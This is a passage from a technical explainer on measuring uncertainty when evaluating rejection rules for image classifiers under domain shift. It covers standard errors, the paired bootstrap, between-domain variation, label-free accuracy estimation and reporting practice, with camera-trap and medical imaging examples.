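The standard error of a classifier's measured accuracy on accepted images is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*), where *a* is its true accuracy on such images and *m* is the number tested. This is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on an unlimited supply of such images. At 85% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.8 points with 400 accepted images and about 5 points with 50. A range of two standard errors either side of the measured accuracy contains the true value about 95% of the time. For a measured accuracy of 85%, that range is 81% to 89% with 400 images and 75% to 95% with 50.

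OOD-Gain needs its own calculation, because the accepted images are part of the full set. For a given coverage *c*, with accuracy *r* on the rejected images, its standard error is

(1 − *c*) · √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*<sub>accepted</sub> + *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*<sub>rejected</sub>)

This gives 1.6 points for Rule F and 0.6 for Rule S. Rule S's gain of 4.9 points is small but clearly not due to chance. ID-Gain also includes sampling error from the familiar test set. With 1,000 familiar images and 90% accuracy on them, Rule F's ID-Gain of −5 has a standard error of 2 points and a 95% range of about −9 to −1.

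These figures assume that the images are independent. If each passing animal triggers five nearly identical frames, 400 accepted images may contain only about 80 independent ones, and the standard error of the accuracy rises from 1.8 to 4 points.

### Comparing two rules on the same images

When two rules run on the same images, their results tend to be correlated, so treating them as separate samples exaggerates the uncertainty about the difference. In the earlier comparison at equal coverage, the classifier was right on 344 of the 400 images accepted with Rule S's score and 340 of the 400 accepted with Rule F's. With 300 images in both accepted sets and about 85% accuracy on the other 100 in each, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if the two sets are treated as independent. The observed one-point lead could be chance under either calculation,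 but a four-point lead would be convincing only under the paired one.

A paired bootstrap handles this without a special formula:

1. Draw 1,000 images at random from the 1,000 test images, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep each image's label, the classifier's answer and both rules' decisions together.
3. Calculate the difference between the rules in accuracy, gains and coverage.
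4. Repeat many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Sourav and colleagues used this method, with 10,000 repetitions, to compare two ways of combining networks. On REFUGE, the average of the accuracies on glaucoma and on healthy eyes improved by 7.4 points, with a range of 5.1 to 9.5. Another collection, PAPILA, has photographs of both eyes of each patient, so they drew patients instead of images. The improvement there was 2 points, with a range of −2.8 to 6.3. A camera-trap team could draw whole bursts or whole days in the same way.

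Making several comparisons also increases the probability that at least one will appear significant by chance. On a third collection, G1020, the range of 0.2 to 5.9 points excluded zero, but the result was no longer significant at the usual 5% level after a correction for testing three secondary collections.

Resampling images does not account for differences between training runs. On RFMiD, a collection that Sourav and colleagues had seen during development, the average improvement over three runs was 4.9 points. Resampling gave a range of 3.5 to 6.4 points, but the improvements in individual runs ranged from −1.9 to 12.5. Yu, Zhang and colleagues left TerraIncognita out of their new rankings because its results fluctuated so much. That collection supplies most of the evidence for feature-based scores, so repeating training runs is especially important there.

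### Why more images cannot replace more domains

Thousands of images from one new camera can show precisely how well a rule works at that camera, but little about how well it will work at another. For Deep-KNN, the median OOD-Gains at the four camera locations were 30, 23, 42 and 34 points, an average of about 32. If the locations were a random sample from a roughly normal distribution, the 95% range for the average over all such locations would be 20 to 45 points. The range for a fifth location would be about 4 to 60 points. More images from the same four cameras would hardly narrow either range, because most of the variation is between cameras.

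Even these ranges are approximate, because the locations are not a random sample of all possible sites and the tests share training data, with each classifier trained on three of the four locations. The 2,592 experiments that Müller and colleagues ran call for the same caution, because most of them repeat the same 32 domains with other classifiers and scores, and those domains come from only six collections.

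### Reading medians and ranges

In their main results, Müller and colleagues report a median OOD-Gain of 32 for Deep-KNN on the camera-trap images, with a range of 12 to 51. The range is labeled a 90% confidence interval in the caption, but according to the appendix it runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile over test domains and classifiers. It therefore shows how much the 36 individual results (four locations times nine classifiers) varied, not how uncertain the median is. More experiments would make the median more precise but would not necessarily narrow the range.

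Comparing two scores requires the differences between them within each experiment, because one score can be better in every experiment even when their ranges overlap. On PACS, for example, OOD-Gain ranged from 1 to 18 points for Deep-KNN and from 1 to 14 for maximum softmax probability. Much of this spread comes from differences between domains, since photos leave little to gain with any score.

The three medians in a row may also come from three different experiments, so the equations that link the gains hold only roughly between them, and any figure calculated by combining them, such as the number of right answers lost, is approximate. On TerraIncognita, subtracting the published median ID-Gain from the median OOD-Gain gives a shift gap of 35 to 42 points, depending on the score, although the true gap is the same for every score.

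A median over domains can also hide the worst results. On DomainNet, Deep-KNN's ID-Gain was −40 points on infographics and −48 on quick drawings, but its median was −6, which looks like a near recovery.

### When labels are missing

Measuring either gain requires labels from the new domain. Once a rule is in use, the biologist identifies only the images it rejects, and nobody checks the ones it accepts, so the labels that accumulate are not enough to measure either gain. With Rule F, the classifier would have been right on 43.3% of the rejected images, compared with 60% of all images and 85% of accepted ones.

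Labeling a random sample of the accepted images solves this problem. If the biologist labels all 600 rejected images and 200 of the 400 accepted ones, the standard error of the OOD-Gain is 1.9 points, compared with 1.6 points for labeling all 1,000.

Some methods estimate accuracy without labels from the new domain. Average thresholded confidence, for example, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those images. The share of new images above the same threshold is then the estimated accuracy on the new images. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. They called a method effective on a dataset if its ranking of the models correlated above 0.7 with the ranking by true accuracy.

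Nine of the ten methods worked on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. Most failed on natural shifts, and none worked on either camera-trap collection, iWildCam or TerraIncognita. However, nine methods worked on NICO++, which has natural changes of background, and only four worked on corrupted ImageNet images and two on a smaller version of that test.

A method that ranks models well may still not give a usable estimate of their accuracy. It could overestimate every model's accuracy by 20 points and still rank them perfectly. Confidence-based estimates have a further problem when the rejection rule also uses confidence. Removing the least confident answers always raises the average confidence of the rest, so a team using average confidence as its estimate would predict a gain even where accuracy fell, as it did on the new thyroid images.

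Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, address a shift combined with selective labels, where earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone recorded. A hospital may know a test result only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. Their method needs partly labelled data from the old source and unlabelled data from the new one. In its simplest form, it multiplies each observed loss by two weights:

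(how common such cases are in the new source ÷ how common in the old) × (1 ÷ the chance that such a case has a label)

If a kind of image is twice as common at the new site as at the old one, and a quarter of the old site's images of that kind are labelled, each labelled example gets a weight of eight. The full estimator combines these weights with a model that predicts the loss, to reduce the effect of errors in either. On intensive-care records from the eICU database, its estimates were closer to the true loss than those of methods that corrected only for the shift or only for the missing labels.

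The method rests on four assumptions:

- Among old cases with the same recorded features, whether a case has a label does not depend on its outcome.
- The relation between features and outcomes is the same in both sources.
- Every kind of old case has some chance of a label.
- No kind of case is vastly more common in the new source than in the old.

Data cannot directly confirm the first two. A rejection rule can break the third if the biologist sees only rejected images, because accepted images at the old cameras then never get a label. Sending a small random share of accepted images for review would restore it.

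### What to report

Readers may put a different price on errors and withheld answers than the team does, so they need the separate figures and not just one summary. For Rule F, a report would include:

- **Accuracy before rejection on both datasets:** 90% on familiar images and 60% on new ones.
- **Both coverages:** 95% on familiar test images and 40% on new ones.
- **Both gains, with their uncertainty:** an OOD-Gain of 25 points (22 to 28) and an ID-Gain of −5 (−9 to −1).
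- **Right answers lost:** 260 of the 1,000 new images.
- **The full accuracy–coverage curve:** preferably next to the perfect-ordering bound, as Rabanser and Papernot plot it.
- **Results for each domain:** separate figures for every new site, as well as any average.
- **Random rejection at the same coverage:** 60% accuracy on average, and usually within 4 points of that.
- **Maximum softmax probability at the same coverage:** 86% accuracy, one point above Rule F.
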